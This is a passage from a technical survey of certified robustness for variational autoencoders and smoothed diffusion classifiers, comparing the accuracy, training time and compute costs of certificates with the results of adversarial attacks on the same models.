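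The ordinary diffusion classifier still seems to lack a useful certificate. In 2024 Chen and colleagues suggested that the next step was to find a bound that follows the classifier's changing slope, as smoothing does for votes, but none of these later papers pursues it. Chen and colleagues also noted that if the base classifier has a small Lipschitz constant, its smoothed version changes more slowly than the standard theorem assumes. This would enlarge the certified radius, but the improvement has no closed-form expression, and their reported radii do not include it.

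## What the guarantee costs in accuracy, image quality and computing

Certified models usually do worse on unaltered data than comparable uncertified models, and they need more computing. For VAEs, the main drawbacks are lower image quality and longer training. Smoothed diffusion classifiers need no retraining, but they lose accuracy, and certifying one image requires running the network millions of times.

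### Certified VAEs on clean data

The table compares ordinary VAEs with certified ones on unperturbed test data. A higher ELBO or signal-to-noise ratio is better, and so is a lower mean squared error.

| Method and data | Measure | Ordinary VAE | Certified VAE (training radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| proVAE, MNIST | ELBO | −28.36 | −43.41 (0.1) |
| proVAE, CIFAR-10 | ELBO | −76.13 | −138.55 (0.1) |
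| CIVET, MNIST | mean squared error | 0.0023 | 0.0027 (0.1), 0.0031 (0.3) |
| CIVET, CIFAR-10 | mean squared error | 0.0041 | 0.0049 (2/255), 0.0062 (8/255) |
| Lipschitz-VAE, CIFAR-10 | mean squared error | 0.0041 | 0.0083 (2/255), 0.0112 (8/255) |
| CIVET, wireless | signal-to-noise ratio | 17.79 dB | 16.58 dB (15%), 15.82 dB (25%) |

The proVAE rows come from Condessa and Kolter, and the others come from Xu and colleagues. The CIVET and Lipschitz rows for CIFAR-10 are comparable because both methods used the same convolutional design, apart from the activation function. The proVAE figures are not comparable with the rest because they are ELBOs rather than reconstruction errors and come from different networks.

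With proVAE, the ELBO falls by about 0.02 per pixel value on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The total drop is larger on CIFAR-10 (62, compared with 15 on MNIST) because its images contain about four times as many pixel values.

Condessa and Kolter say that training for very small perturbations adds robustness while lowering the ELBO only slightly. Their figures only partly support this. A training radius of 0.01 lowers the ELBO to −32.35 on MNIST and −92.74 on CIFAR-10, more than a quarter of the drop at radius 0.1 on each dataset. Increasing the radius to 0.05 lowers it relatively little further, to −36.78 and −105.17. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the total drop occurs between 0.05 and 0.1, where the ELBO reaches −138.55. But a radius of 0.1 is over three times the usual 8/255, so that figure overstates the drop at common radii.

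The quality of generated images also declines. Condessa and Kolter give no numerical measure of sample quality, but in their example pictures, digits become less sharp as the training radius grows, and CIFAR-10 samples degenerate into blurs. Xu and colleagues measured how well CIVET reconstructs existing inputs, which provides little evidence about the quality of images it would generate from the prior.

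On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, CIVET's typical pixel error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with 16 for the ordinary VAE and 27 for the Lipschitz-VAE. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues compared the two certified methods on a smaller, fully connected network. At radius 0.1, the clean error was 0.0049 for the Lipschitz-VAE and 0.0038 for CIVET. They list no ordinary VAE of that design, so the results show that CIVET adds less error than the Lipschitz-VAE, but not how much either method adds.

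The wireless task uses a VAE called FIRE, which takes measurements of the radio channel from a phone to a base station and predicts the channel in the other direction. The radius is a percentage of the average signal amplitude. A fall from 17.79 to 15.82 dB in the ratio of signal power to squared error means the error grows from 1.7% to 2.6% of the signal's power. In return, the certified ratio at radius 25% rises from −2.35 dB, where the error could exceed the signal, to 13.88 dB. Xu and colleagues report that the certified model still beats conventional methods that use no machine learning.

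Adversarial training worsens results on clean data much less than CIVET does. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, it raised the clean error only from 0.0041 to 0.0043, and on the wireless task at 25% it lowered the ratio only to 17.40 dB. But VAEs trained this way have poor certificates. Most of CIVET's loss on clean data therefore seems to come from making the bounds tight enough to give useful certificates.

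### Smoothed diffusion classifiers on clean data

The best smoothed classifier of Chen and colleagues, APNDC with 1,000 noise levels, correctly labels 91.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at the setting for radii up to 0.75, but only 77.3% at the setting for radius 1.0, which uses more smoothing noise. With 10,000 votes, noise of $\sigma=0.25$ cannot certify a radius above 0.80, so a radius of 1.0 requires a higher level, most likely 0.5, the next one they tried.

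| Method | Clean accuracy, small radii | Clean accuracy, radius 1.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 91.2% | 77.3% | 13.9 |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 89.5% | 76.2% | 13.3 |
| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | 89.1% | 74.8% | 14.3 |
| One-step denoising | 88.0% | 74.2% | 13.8 |
| DensePure | 87.6% | 73.6% | 14.0 |

All five methods lose about 14 points, whether they choose the label with a diffusion model or a conventional classifier, so the noise itself is the likely cause. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, APNDC's clean accuracy falls from 54.4% at the setting for the two smaller radii to 43.5% at the setting for the two larger ones.

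Without smoothing, the ordinary diffusion classifier reached 94.9% on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Smoothing lowers accuracy by about 4 points at the lower noise level and 18 at the higher one. With tests of this size, the 4-point drop is only just over two standard errors. Ordinary classifiers pretrained on large outside datasets have exceeded 99% on CIFAR-10 for several years. APNDC's accuracy is about 8 points lower than theirs for small radii and 22 points lower for a radius of 1.0. Some of this gap is unrelated to certification, because the diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10 alone.

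Classifiers with nearly the same certified accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy on clean images. At radius 1.0, APNDC certifies 38.2% of images, while MACER and Consistency, two methods that train a classifier on noisy images, certify 38.0% and 37.8%. At that setting, clean accuracy is 77.3% for APNDC, 66.0% for MACER and 52.3% for Consistency.

### Why certified models lose detail

Smoothing noise of $\sigma=0.5$ has a standard deviation of about 128 brightness steps. Averaging 4 by 4 blocks of pixels reduces this noise to a manageable level in a large photograph, as in the earlier example, but leaves a CIFAR-10 image with only 8 by 8 blocks. Chen and colleagues note that in low-resolution datasets with many classes, even a little noise can make an image impossible to classify. Unlike the ordinary diffusion classifier, a smoothed one never receives a nearly clean copy of the image.

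The vote can also overrule a classifier that is right about the clean image. Suppose the base classifier picks the class of the nearest known image, and the correct one has five neighbours from another class, each 0.5 away in a direction perpendicular to the others. A noisy copy keeps the right label only if the noise moves it less than 0.25 towards every neighbour. The probability of this is

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{0.25}{\sigma}\Big)^5$$

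which is 97% for $\sigma=0.1$ but only 42% for $\sigma=0.25$. At the higher noise level the other class wins the vote. Fine distinctions between classes disappear in this way even if the base classifier has learned them perfectly.

A small Lipschitz constant reduces detail because it forces the codes of different images apart. If a vertical stroke 20 pixels high moves sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white, so the image changes by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. A decoder with a constant of 5 can draw both versions only if their codes are at least 1.3 apart, and with a constant of 1 they must be at least 6.3 apart. In a model with ten latent numbers, the codes for every position of every stroke soon no longer fit in the region where the prior puts most of its probability. A grey smear across the possible positions then gives a lower squared error than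 a sharp stroke in the wrong place.

Interval training favours blurry images because it penalises the worst-case error. Suppose a sharp decoder makes a pixel at the edge of a stroke black for some codes in the latent box and white for others. The pixel's interval is $[0,1]$, so its worst squared error is 1 whether the target is black or white. A decoder that always makes the pixel mid-grey has a worst squared error of only 0.25, so training favours it, even though the sharp decoder may be right for most codes.

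### Training time

Xu and colleagues timed the VAE methods on an Nvidia A100 GPU. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, standard training took 45 minutes, adversarial training 68, the Lipschitz-VAE 73 and CIVET 296. CIVET also took about six times as long as standard training on MNIST (93 minutes against 16) and on the wireless task (118 against 18).

The CIVET paper attributes the extra training time mainly to the method's three passes through the decoder, one for each latent box. This can't be the whole explanation. Training with only the 95% box took 86 minutes, 41 more than standard training. If every box added 41 minutes, training with three would take 168 minutes, but CIVET took 296.

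The single-box version of CIVET is a good compromise when training time matters. On CIFAR-10, its clean error was 0.0075 and its certified error was 0.0219. Both are higher than full CIVET's (0.0062 and 0.0153) but lower than the Lipschitz-VAE's (0.0112 and 0.0267). It took 13 minutes longer to train than the Lipschitz-VAE.

### Network evaluations per certified image

Once a VAE is trained, certifying it takes little computing. Interval propagation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes, and a Lipschitz-VAE with fixed latent standard deviations needs no calculation per image. But the smoothing methods run their networks again for every vote. The table gives the approximate number of diffusion model evaluations for one CIFAR-10 image.

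| Method | Votes | Evaluations per vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 100,000 | 1 | $10^5$ |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 10,000 | 1,000 | $10^7$ |
| DensePure | 100,000 | 400 | $4\times10^7$ |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 10,000 | 10,000 | $10^8$ |

These totals differ from the published ones. Chen and colleagues multiply the number of votes by the numbers of noise levels and classes. They report $10^8$ evaluations for APNDC with 100 noise levels, but $10{,}000\times100\times10=10^7$. Their figure of $10^9$ for 1,000 noise levels is also ten times too large. The appendix gives correct products for ImageNet but doesn't restate the CIFAR-10 counts.

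The APNDC paper's count of $4\times10^8$ evaluations for DensePure appears to contain the same error, since 100,000 votes at 400 evaluations each make $4\times10^7$. Its claim that APNDC with 100 noise levels needs a quarter of DensePure's evaluations therefore still holds. With 1,000 noise levels, which give the highest accuracy, APNDC needs two and a half times as many evaluations as DensePure.

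On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, scoring all 1,000 classes at 100 noise levels for each of 1,000 votes would take $10^8$ evaluations. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would take about three million seconds, or 35 days, per image on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card. Sift-and-refine, which drops unlikely classes early, reduces the time to about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours. At that rate, certifying their 512 test images would take one card more than a year and a half.

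"Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers" describes APNDC as more efficient than DensePure, which takes about 300,000 seconds per image, but that figure is for 10,000 votes. With equal numbers of votes, APNDC would take roughly three times as long as DensePure. The paper also claims a thousandfold reduction in computing on ImageNet, but its timings show a factor of 30 from sift-and-refine, or 300 if the cut from 1,000 noise levels to 100 is included.

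Predicting a label without certifying it needs fewer votes but is still slow. On CIFAR-10, a vote over 100 noisy copies takes 100,000 evaluations with 100 noise levels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the running time limits real-world use and that the benefits are mainly theoretical for now.

### Cheaper certificates that hold only on average

Using fewer votes would save the most computing, but with standard smoothing it also reduces the certified radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a proxy certificate that replaces the votes with a single test. The program runs the classifier on one noisy copy of the image and approves the label if the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold.

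The method sets the threshold in advance on a few hundred unlabelled images, the calibration set. It runs the full smoothing certificate on each image, then picks the lowest threshold at which the quick test approves few enough of the images that failed. The goal is that at most 5% of future inputs are approved by the quick test despite having a label changed by a perturbation.

An attacker can also use the perturbation to make approval more likely, so the limit during calibration has to be stricter than 5%. By the smoothing formula, a perturbation of length $r$ can raise an approval rate of $p$ to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$. Keeping this below 5% requires

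$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\;\le\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration images and $k$ the number of failures that the quick test approves. The added ones allow for the unseen test image. With $\sigma=0.5$, the right-hand side is 1.6% at radius 0.25 and 0.41% at 0.5, so a set of 500 images allows only one wrong approval at radius 0.5. At 0.75 the limit is 0.083%, and no threshold can meet it with fewer than about 1,200 images. The experiments used between 200 and 500, which explains why the basic method certifies nothing at that radius.

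The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for the full certificate and the proxy, both with $\sigma=0.5$. For the proxy, "certified" means approved under the weaker guarantee.

| l2 radius | ResNet-50, full | ResNet-50, proxy | Denoiser and BEiT, full | Denoiser and BEiT, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 55.2% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | – | 48.2% | – |

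For ResNet-50, the full procedure uses 2,000 noisy copies per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The proxy still needs the 50 copies for the label but only one for the certification step, which reduces the total to 51, a factor of 39. The paper also gives a factor of 1,950, which counts only the certification step.

A second mode runs the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. At radius 0.14, this mode needed an average of 829 evaluations per image and approved 72.4% of images, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate alone. The full certificate is sound, and it would not have approved the additional images. Using more noisy copies of each calibration image also raises the proxy's approval rate. With 20,000 copies, the proxy approved 38.9% of images at radius 0.75 for the denoiser and BEiT, still well below the 59.8% that the full certificate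 approved.

The proxy gives no guarantee for individual images, whereas standard smoothing has at most a 0.1% chance of error on any given image at the usual setting. The proxy's 5% guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over future images, calibration sets and noise draws. The error rate can be higher for a rare class or an unlucky calibration set, and the guarantee no longer holds if clean images stop resembling the calibration images. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could focus on the kinds the proxy handles badly.

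The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. At radius 0.5 with ResNet-50, the proxy approves 29% of images, so the guarantee alone would allow about one in six approvals to be wrong. The measured error rate was far lower, at 0.26% of all images, or about 1% of approvals. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* recommends the method for uses that can tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

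The paper did not test diffusion classifiers, which would benefit most. APNDC with 100 noise levels needs about 1,000 evaluations per vote on CIFAR-10, so 51 votes would take 51,000 evaluations instead of ten million. It is not yet known whether APNDC's confidence on a single noisy copy predicts robustness well enough.

### Choosing a radius

The choice should start from the perturbation the system must withstand, measured by its l2 length $\rho$. Covering every l-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires $\rho=1.74$, more than twice the largest radius at which APNDC keeps its clean accuracy of 91.2%. For a given $\rho$, the number of votes sets a minimum noise level $\sigma$. With 10,000 votes, $\sigma$ must be greater than about $\rho/3.2$, which is 0.31 for a radius of 1.0 and 0.54 for 1.74.

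The next step is to run the classifier at several noise levels above this minimum, using images that are not in the final test, and plot clean accuracy and certified accuracy at $\rho$ against $\sigma$. Clean accuracy generally falls as the noise grows. Certified accuracy is zero below the minimum, rises to a peak and then falls as the noise hides the object. Both accuracies are lower beyond the peak, so the best noise level lies between the minimum and the peak.

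Where it lies depends on how common attacks are. If a share $q$ of inputs has been attacked, and attacks are equally likely on all images, the guaranteed average accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{certified accuracy}$$

For $\rho=1.0$, APNDC's low-noise setting has a clean accuracy of 91.2% and certifies no inputs, while its higher-noise setting has a clean accuracy of 77.3% and certifies 38.2% of inputs. The higher-noise setting has the higher guaranteed average accuracy only if more than about 27% of inputs are attacked. This comparison favours the higher-noise setting because it assumes that every attack on the low-noise classifier succeeds.

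An average is the wrong criterion if one successful attack could do serious harm. The system should then refuse every input it cannot certify at radius $\rho$. At $\rho = 1.0$, APNDC would correctly classify only about 38% of clean images.

For a VAE, the training radius takes the place of $\sigma$, and each point on the plot requires training a new model. On the wireless task, raising CIVET's radius from 15% to 25% lowers the clean ratio from 16.58 to 15.82 dB and the certified ratio from 15.02 to 13.88 dB. If the radio link needs at least 14 dB under attack, the certified ratio is high enough at a radius of 20%, where it is 14.61 dB, but not at 25%.

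## Testing the certificate against attacks on the same model

On the wireless task at a radius of 25%, CIVET's certified ratio of 13.88 dB falls just short of a 14 dB requirement. The model may still meet the requirement, because the certified ratio is only a lower bound on the worst-case ratio. An attack gives an upper bound, since the worst case is at least as bad as anything an attack achieves. Running both on the same model therefore gives a range that contains the true worst-case ratio.

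Let $B$ be the certified error, $A$ the error under attack and $W$ the true worst-case error. Then $A\le W\le B$, and

$$B-A=(B-W)+(W-A)$$

$B-W$ is the looseness of the bound, and $W-A$ is the shortfall of the attack. Neither can be negative, so a small gap $B-A$ proves that the bound is tight and the attack is strong. If the gap is large, at least one of them is poor, but we can't tell which from the gap alone. For metrics where higher is better, such as ELBOs, accuracies and signal-to-noise ratios, the order of the three numbers reverses.

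### Making the two figures comparable

As with accuracies, the inequality holds only for the same model, test images and perturbation set. Researchers usually train a new certified model for each radius, so two rows with the same method name often describe different networks and are easy to mistake for the same model.

Averages can also hide a mistake. If an attack on one image does more damage than that image's certificate allows, the proof, the program or the comparison is wrong, even if the average attacked error is well below the average certified error. It is therefore best to compare the figures image by image before averaging. With several attacks, the evaluator should keep the worst result for each image, which gives an average at least as high as that of any single attack.

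A real attacker has to choose the perturbation before the VAE randomly draws its latent code. For a fair test, the evaluator therefore searches for a perturbation that does damage across many draws, then measures the damage on new draws. Reusing the draws from the search would make the attack look stronger than it is.

The error measured under attack must also be the same quantity that the certificate bounds. In the toy VAE, CIVET's certified threshold of 0.18 is exact, but the average error under the optimal attack is only 0.10. Someone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the bound is 1.8 times too high.

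An attack on a smoothed classifier succeeds only if it changes the winner of the vote. The guarantee usually allows a 0.1% chance of error per image, so one successful attack among a thousand certified images would not prove that the program has a bug.

### CIVET under two attacks

Xu and colleagues attacked each VAE at the same l-infinity radius as its certificate. They used a maximum damage attack, which searches for the perturbation that changes the reconstruction most, and a latent space attack, which searches for the one that moves the encoder's distribution furthest in KL divergence. Each cell in the table gives the mean squared error under the more damaging attack, then the certified error, and in brackets the certified error divided by the attacked error.

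| Data and radius | Ordinary VAE | Adversarially trained VAE | CIVET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0873, 0.1426 (1.63) | 0.0102, 0.0648 (6.35) | 0.0078, 0.0089 (1.14) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0922, 0.1884 (2.04) | 0.0386, 0.0972 (2.52) | 0.0261, 0.0274 (1.05) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0216, 0.0340 (1.57) | 0.0068, 0.0167 (2.46) | 0.0054, 0.0055 (1.02) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0801, 0.2098 (2.62) | 0.0173, 0.0760 (4.39) | 0.0124, 0.0153 (1.23) |

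On MNIST at radius 0.1, the true worst-case error of the CIVET model lies between 0.0078 and 0.0089. The certified bound is therefore at most 14% too high, and no future attack can raise the error much above what these two attacks reached. For the adversarially trained model, the true worst-case error could be anywhere between 0.0102 and 0.0648.

The three models in each row have the same architecture and were checked with the same verifier, so the gap between certified and attacked error depends strongly on how the weights were trained. At radius 0.1 on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the attacked error by a factor of 8.6 but the certified error by a factor of only 2.2. Only CIVET's training also keeps the intervals narrow, so a wide gap is not evidence that a model is fragile.

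A model that is not robust can also have a narrow gap. The ordinary VAE's ratio is only 1.63 at radius 0.1 because the attacks already ruin its output. An entirely black reconstruction would have a mean squared error of about 0.11 on MNIST, not much more than the 0.0873 that the attacks achieved.

Comparing one model's certified error with another's attacked error can prove which model is more robust. In all four rows, CIVET's certified error is lower than the attacked error of the adversarially trained model. CIVET's average worst-case error is therefore lower, and this will remain true under any future attack. Adversarial training is provably better than ordinary training in three of the four rows. The exception is MNIST at radius 0.3, where the adversarially trained model's certified error of 0.0972 exceeds the ordinary model's attacked error of 0.0922.

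These rankings are based on the assumption that the attacked and certified figures measure the same thing. Xu and colleagues computed their results for a probability of 95%, but they don't explain how they treated the random draw when measuring attacks. If the attacked figures are averages over draws, the rankings should still hold, because the 95% threshold is normally higher than the average. The gaps would then be partly due to the choice of measure, as in the toy example.

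Under a single attack, CIVET does not always win. Adversarial training has the lower error in three of the eight comparisons:

| Setting and attack | Adversarial training: clean, attacked | CIVET: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, latent space | 0.0027, 0.0154 | 0.0031, 0.0163 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, maximum damage | 0.0041, 0.0049 | 0.0049, 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, maximum damage | 0.0043, 0.0093 | 0.0062, 0.0124 |

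Xu and colleagues attribute such cases to CIVET's higher error on clean images. This fully explains the result at 2/255, where the attack raised CIVET's error by less than it raised the adversarially trained model's. At 8/255, the clean errors differ by 0.0019 and the attacked errors by 0.0031, so the attack also did somewhat more damage to CIVET. In each of these settings, the other attack did more harm to the adversarially trained model, so CIVET has the lower error when each model is judged by the worse of its two results.

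### Telling a loose bound from a weak attack

Researchers can look for the cause of a gap between certified and attacked error by keeping the weights fixed and improving the verifier and the attack separately. If a tighter verifier lowers the certified error, the old bound was loose by at least that amount. If a stronger attack raises the attacked error, the old attack underestimated the error by at least the increase, and any gap that remains is unexplained.

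A simple way to tighten a bound is to split the perturbation set, bound each part separately and keep the worst result. In the toy VAE, proVAE's interval rule gives an upper bound of 0.058 on the average squared error. The true value is 0.0025 for every allowed input, so a stronger attack could not have found a larger error. Cutting the input interval into ten equal pieces lowers the bound to 0.0045 without changing the model, which shows that nearly all of the gap between the first bound and the true value was looseness.

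Splitting every pixel's interval in half would give $2^{784}$ boxes for an MNIST image, so verifiers for real networks instead split a few well-chosen quantities, such as ReLU units whose inputs may be negative or positive, or replace intervals with linear relaxations. On a very small network, an exact solver can compute $W$ exactly.

Randomized smoothing can also produce a gap because the number of votes limits how large the certified radius can be. If more votes raise the certified accuracy, the earlier figure was partly a result of limited sampling.

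To check whether an attack is strong enough, one can try more starting points, more steps and different objectives, and see whether the damage still grows. Some failures are visible in the published figures alone. An attack that directly maximises the change in the output should normally do at least as much damage as one that works on the latent distribution. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, however, the maximum damage attack reached an error of 0.0093, while the latent space attack reached 0.0173. This suggests that the maximum damage attack stopped well short of the worst case. The comparison isn't exact, because the maximum damage attack measures change from the clean reconstruction, while the table measures error against the original image.

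Both causes can be present at once, as they may have been for Analysis by Synthesis.

### A wireless result that an optimal attack could not produce

A larger radius must never improve the model's results, because the perturbation set at 20% contains every perturbation allowed at 15%, so an optimal attacker can do at least as much damage. The wireless results of Xu and colleagues break this rule. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, so the certified figure is now the lower of each pair.

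| Radius | Ordinary VAE, attacked | Ordinary VAE, certified | CIVET, attacked | CIVET, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.35 | 4.12 | 16.27 | 15.02 |
| 20% | 14.32 | 1.28 | 15.98 | 14.61 |
| 25% | 10.16 | −2.35 | 15.43 | 13.88 |

All three rows apparently describe the same ordinary VAE, since ordinary training doesn't depend on the attack radius and the clean ratio is 17.79 dB in each row. Yet the VAE does far better under the 20% attack than under the 15% attack. If the 5.35 dB figure for the 15% attack is right, the attacks at 20% and 25% failed to find perturbations that were already allowed at 15%.

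At 20%, the certified error power is 13 dB above the attacked one, a factor of 20, but most of this gap comes from the attack rather than the certificate. The true ratio at 20% can't exceed 5.35 dB, so the certified figure is at most about 4 dB too low, a factor of 2.6.

A misprint is also possible. The adversarially trained models show the same pattern, with 7.18 dB at 15%, 15.24 dB at 20% and 14.09 dB at 25%. The three models were trained separately, so the pattern is possible but odd. Adding a leading 1 to both 15% figures would give 15.35 and 17.18 dB and restore the expected order in both series. This is only a guess, but if it were correct, adversarial training would beat CIVET's 16.27 dB under the 15% attack.

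CIVET's certified and attacked figures both fall steadily as the radius grows, with gaps of 1.25 to 1.55 dB between them. These gaps may partly reflect a weak attack, because the attack (RAFA) uses one perturbation for all inputs, whereas the certificate covers an attacker who chooses a new one for each input. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that training against universal perturbations alone might give better accuracy with similar robustness. At a radius of 25%, the attack left CIVET at 15.43 dB, above the 14 dB requirement. Nobody has shown that the model fails the requirement at this radius, but the certificate does not rule it out.

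### ProVAE's likelihood bound

Condessa and Kolter ran PGD attacks of radius 0.1 on MNIST and reported the resulting ELBOs for ten digits shown in their paper. For the proVAE model trained at that radius, the attack lowered the ELBO from −41.31 to −50.06. The average certified bound for the same model is −54.49.

The bound covers the whole test set, while the attack covers only ten digits. The clean ELBO is −43.41 on the whole test set, about two units lower than on the ten digits. Comparing drops in ELBO rather than final values removes most of this difference. The attack lowered the ELBO by 8.75, about four fifths of the maximum average drop of 11.08 that the certificate allows. This suggests that the bound is fairly tight, though ten digits are too few for a precise estimate. Under the same kind of attack, the ordinary VAE's ELBO fell by almost 86.

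An attacker can cause part of the drop without making the model fail. The ELBO compares the reconstruction with the perturbed image, so moving each pixel away from its reconstructed value increases the error even if the reconstruction stays the same.

Two other bounds in the paper cover smaller perturbations than the attack used, so the attack results do not contradict them. The proVAE model trained at radius 0.01 has an average certified bound of −36.06, which holds only for perturbations up to 0.01. The attack was ten times as large and lowered the model's ELBO to −59.08 on the ten digits. The bound for the ordinary VAE, −28.36, has a radius of zero and equals the model's clean ELBO.

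The ELBO of the model trained at 0.01 fell by 28 under the attack, about a third of the ordinary VAE's drop. Training for very small perturbations evidently gave the model some resistance well outside its certified radius, but the only evidence for this is the attack result, and a stronger attack might reveal less resistance.

### Lipschitz margins

For a Lipschitz-VAE, the certificate gives a radius instead of an error. Barrett and colleagues compared this radius with an estimated margin, the perturbation length up to which maximum damage attacks move the reconstruction by no more than 8 in at least half of the draws. An attack that misses a damaging perturbation makes this estimate too large, so the true margin lies between the certified radius and the estimate. They state that the estimate is reliable only if the attack is optimised perfectly and the number of draws is unlimited.

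On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, every estimated margin was larger than the certified one. The result was the same with fixed encoder deviations with norms from 0.06 to 0.25 and Lipschitz constants from 5 to 12. The paper presents this as empirical validation of the bounds.

Attacking the same model is a weak test of the certificate, because a very loose bound passes easily. For example, the misprinted margin formula gives too small a radius when the deviation norm is below 1, so a program that used it in that range would have passed the same test.

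Part of the gap comes from averaging the estimate over a sample of images. A global margin must hold for every possible image, so it should be compared with the smallest margin of any image, and an average overstates how loose it is. Some of the rest comes from loose steps in the proof. Barrett and colleagues suggest that loose bounds may be unavoidable for a guarantee fixed before training.

Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that the formula is a large part of the problem. They also trained Lipschitz-VAEs, but certified each test image separately against l-infinity perturbations. On MNIST, the certified error was 1.20 times the worse attacked error at radius 0.1 and 1.19 times at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the ratios were 1.09 at 2/255 and 1.06 at 8/255. Lipschitz-VAEs can therefore have tight certificates, at least in this norm and when the bound is calculated for each image.

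These figures also include the one setting where a Lipschitz-VAE has the better certificate. On the small fully connected MNIST network at radius 0.3, its certified error is 0.0486, compared with 0.0507 for CIVET. The worse attacked errors are 0.0409 and 0.0412, respectively. The ranges between attacked and certified error overlap almost completely, so neither model is provably more robust there. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by contrast, CIVET's certified error of 0.0153 is far below the error of 0.0252 that an attack achieved on the Lipschitz-VAE.

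### Converting between l-infinity and l2

The best-known attack results for diffusion classifiers use l-infinity perturbations of 8/255, whereas the certificates use l2 radii, so comparing them requires checking which perturbation set contains the other. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74. An attacker can always reach this length, because every pixel value can move eight steps in at least one direction. The largest l2 radius for which Chen and colleagues reported certified accuracy in 2024 was 1.0, well below this length.

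A certificate for an l2 ball also covers the largest l-infinity ball inside it, whose radius is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. The table gives the resulting guarantees for APNDC with 1,000 noise levels.

| l2 radius | Certified accuracy | Largest l-infinity radius covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 1.15/255 |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 2.30/255 |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 3.45/255 |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 4.60/255 |

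Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so the certificates cover changes of one to four steps per value. The conversion from l2 to l-infinity is loose because the l2 ball also contains changes concentrated on a few pixels that an l-infinity attacker could not make. A direct l-infinity proof might certify larger changes.

A successful attack within one set of perturbations also limits a classifier's accuracy on any larger set that contains it. In 2023, Chen and colleagues attacked an ordinary diffusion classifier with l-infinity perturbations of 8/255, and it still classified 35.94% of the images correctly. Each successful perturbation has an l2 length of at most 1.74, so the classifier's true accuracy on those images at l2 radius 1.74 is also at most 35.94%. An l2 attack of length 0.5 gives no useful limit on accuracy at l-infinity radius 8/255, because it may change a single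 value by up to half the brightness range.

### Certified and attacked diffusion classifiers

Under l2 attacks of length 0.5, the ordinary diffusion classifier kept an accuracy of 76.95%. Its Lipschitz certificate can't exceed a radius of 0.39, so its certified accuracy at 0.5 is zero. Its true robust accuracy at 0.5 may be anywhere between zero and 76.95%.

Much of this gap probably comes from the bound, which assumes a far steeper slope than those measured. The attacks also clearly work on this model, since they reduced its accuracy to 35.94% at 8/255. Neither observation rules out a more damaging l2 attack.

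APNDC's certified accuracy of 70.7% at l2 radius 0.5 and the 76.95% accuracy under attack come from different classifiers. APNDC takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, while the attacked classifier scores the image directly. APNDC's true robust accuracy is at least about 70.7%, apart from sampling error, and could exceed 76.95%. The two figures therefore do not show whether smoothing makes the diffusion classifier more or less robust.

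A fair test would attack APNDC's vote, but this would take a lot of computation. With 1,000 noise levels, a 100-step attack that averages over 100 noisy copies per step would require about $10^8$ evaluations per image, as many as the certificate itself, plus the work of computing gradients.

The most cited attack result, 75.67% accuracy at 8/255, is for the complete defence from 2023, which Chen and colleagues call the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Before comparing the classes, it adjusts the input within a set l-infinity distance to lower the diffusion model's denoising error without a label. This step raises accuracy under attack from 35.94% to 75.67%.

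Chen and colleagues also asked why the ordinary diffusion classifier was so much less robust than they had hoped. They derived the best possible denoiser for a finite set of images, which returns an average of a class's stored images, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced the noisy input. A classifier built on this denoiser kept 100% accuracy under the same l-infinity and l2 attacks. On attacked images, the trained network had a much larger denoising error than the best possible denoiser. They concluded that either the network estimates the likelihood badly on these images or the ELBO lies far below the likelihood.

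The 100% result is weak evidence about new images, because the stored set included the test images. Each clean test image matches a stored copy exactly, and a small perturbation moves it only slightly away from that copy. For a classifier that picks the class of the nearest stored image, the half-gap rule from the section on class likelihoods would guarantee a radius of half the distance to the nearest stored image of another class. The experiment shows that the weakness lies in the trained network, but it does not show that a better network could reach 100% on images it has never seen.

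### How stronger evaluations lowered earlier claims

Diffusion-based defences have repeatedly lost much of their reported robustness under better attacks. The purification defence DiffPure is the clearest case. The table adds DiffPure's l2 results on CIFAR-10 to the l-infinity results given earlier.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.29% | 80.60% |
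| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 44.53% | 75.59% |

The defence was the same in both rows, so at least 27 points of the original l-infinity result came from a weak attack. The l2 result fell by only five points.

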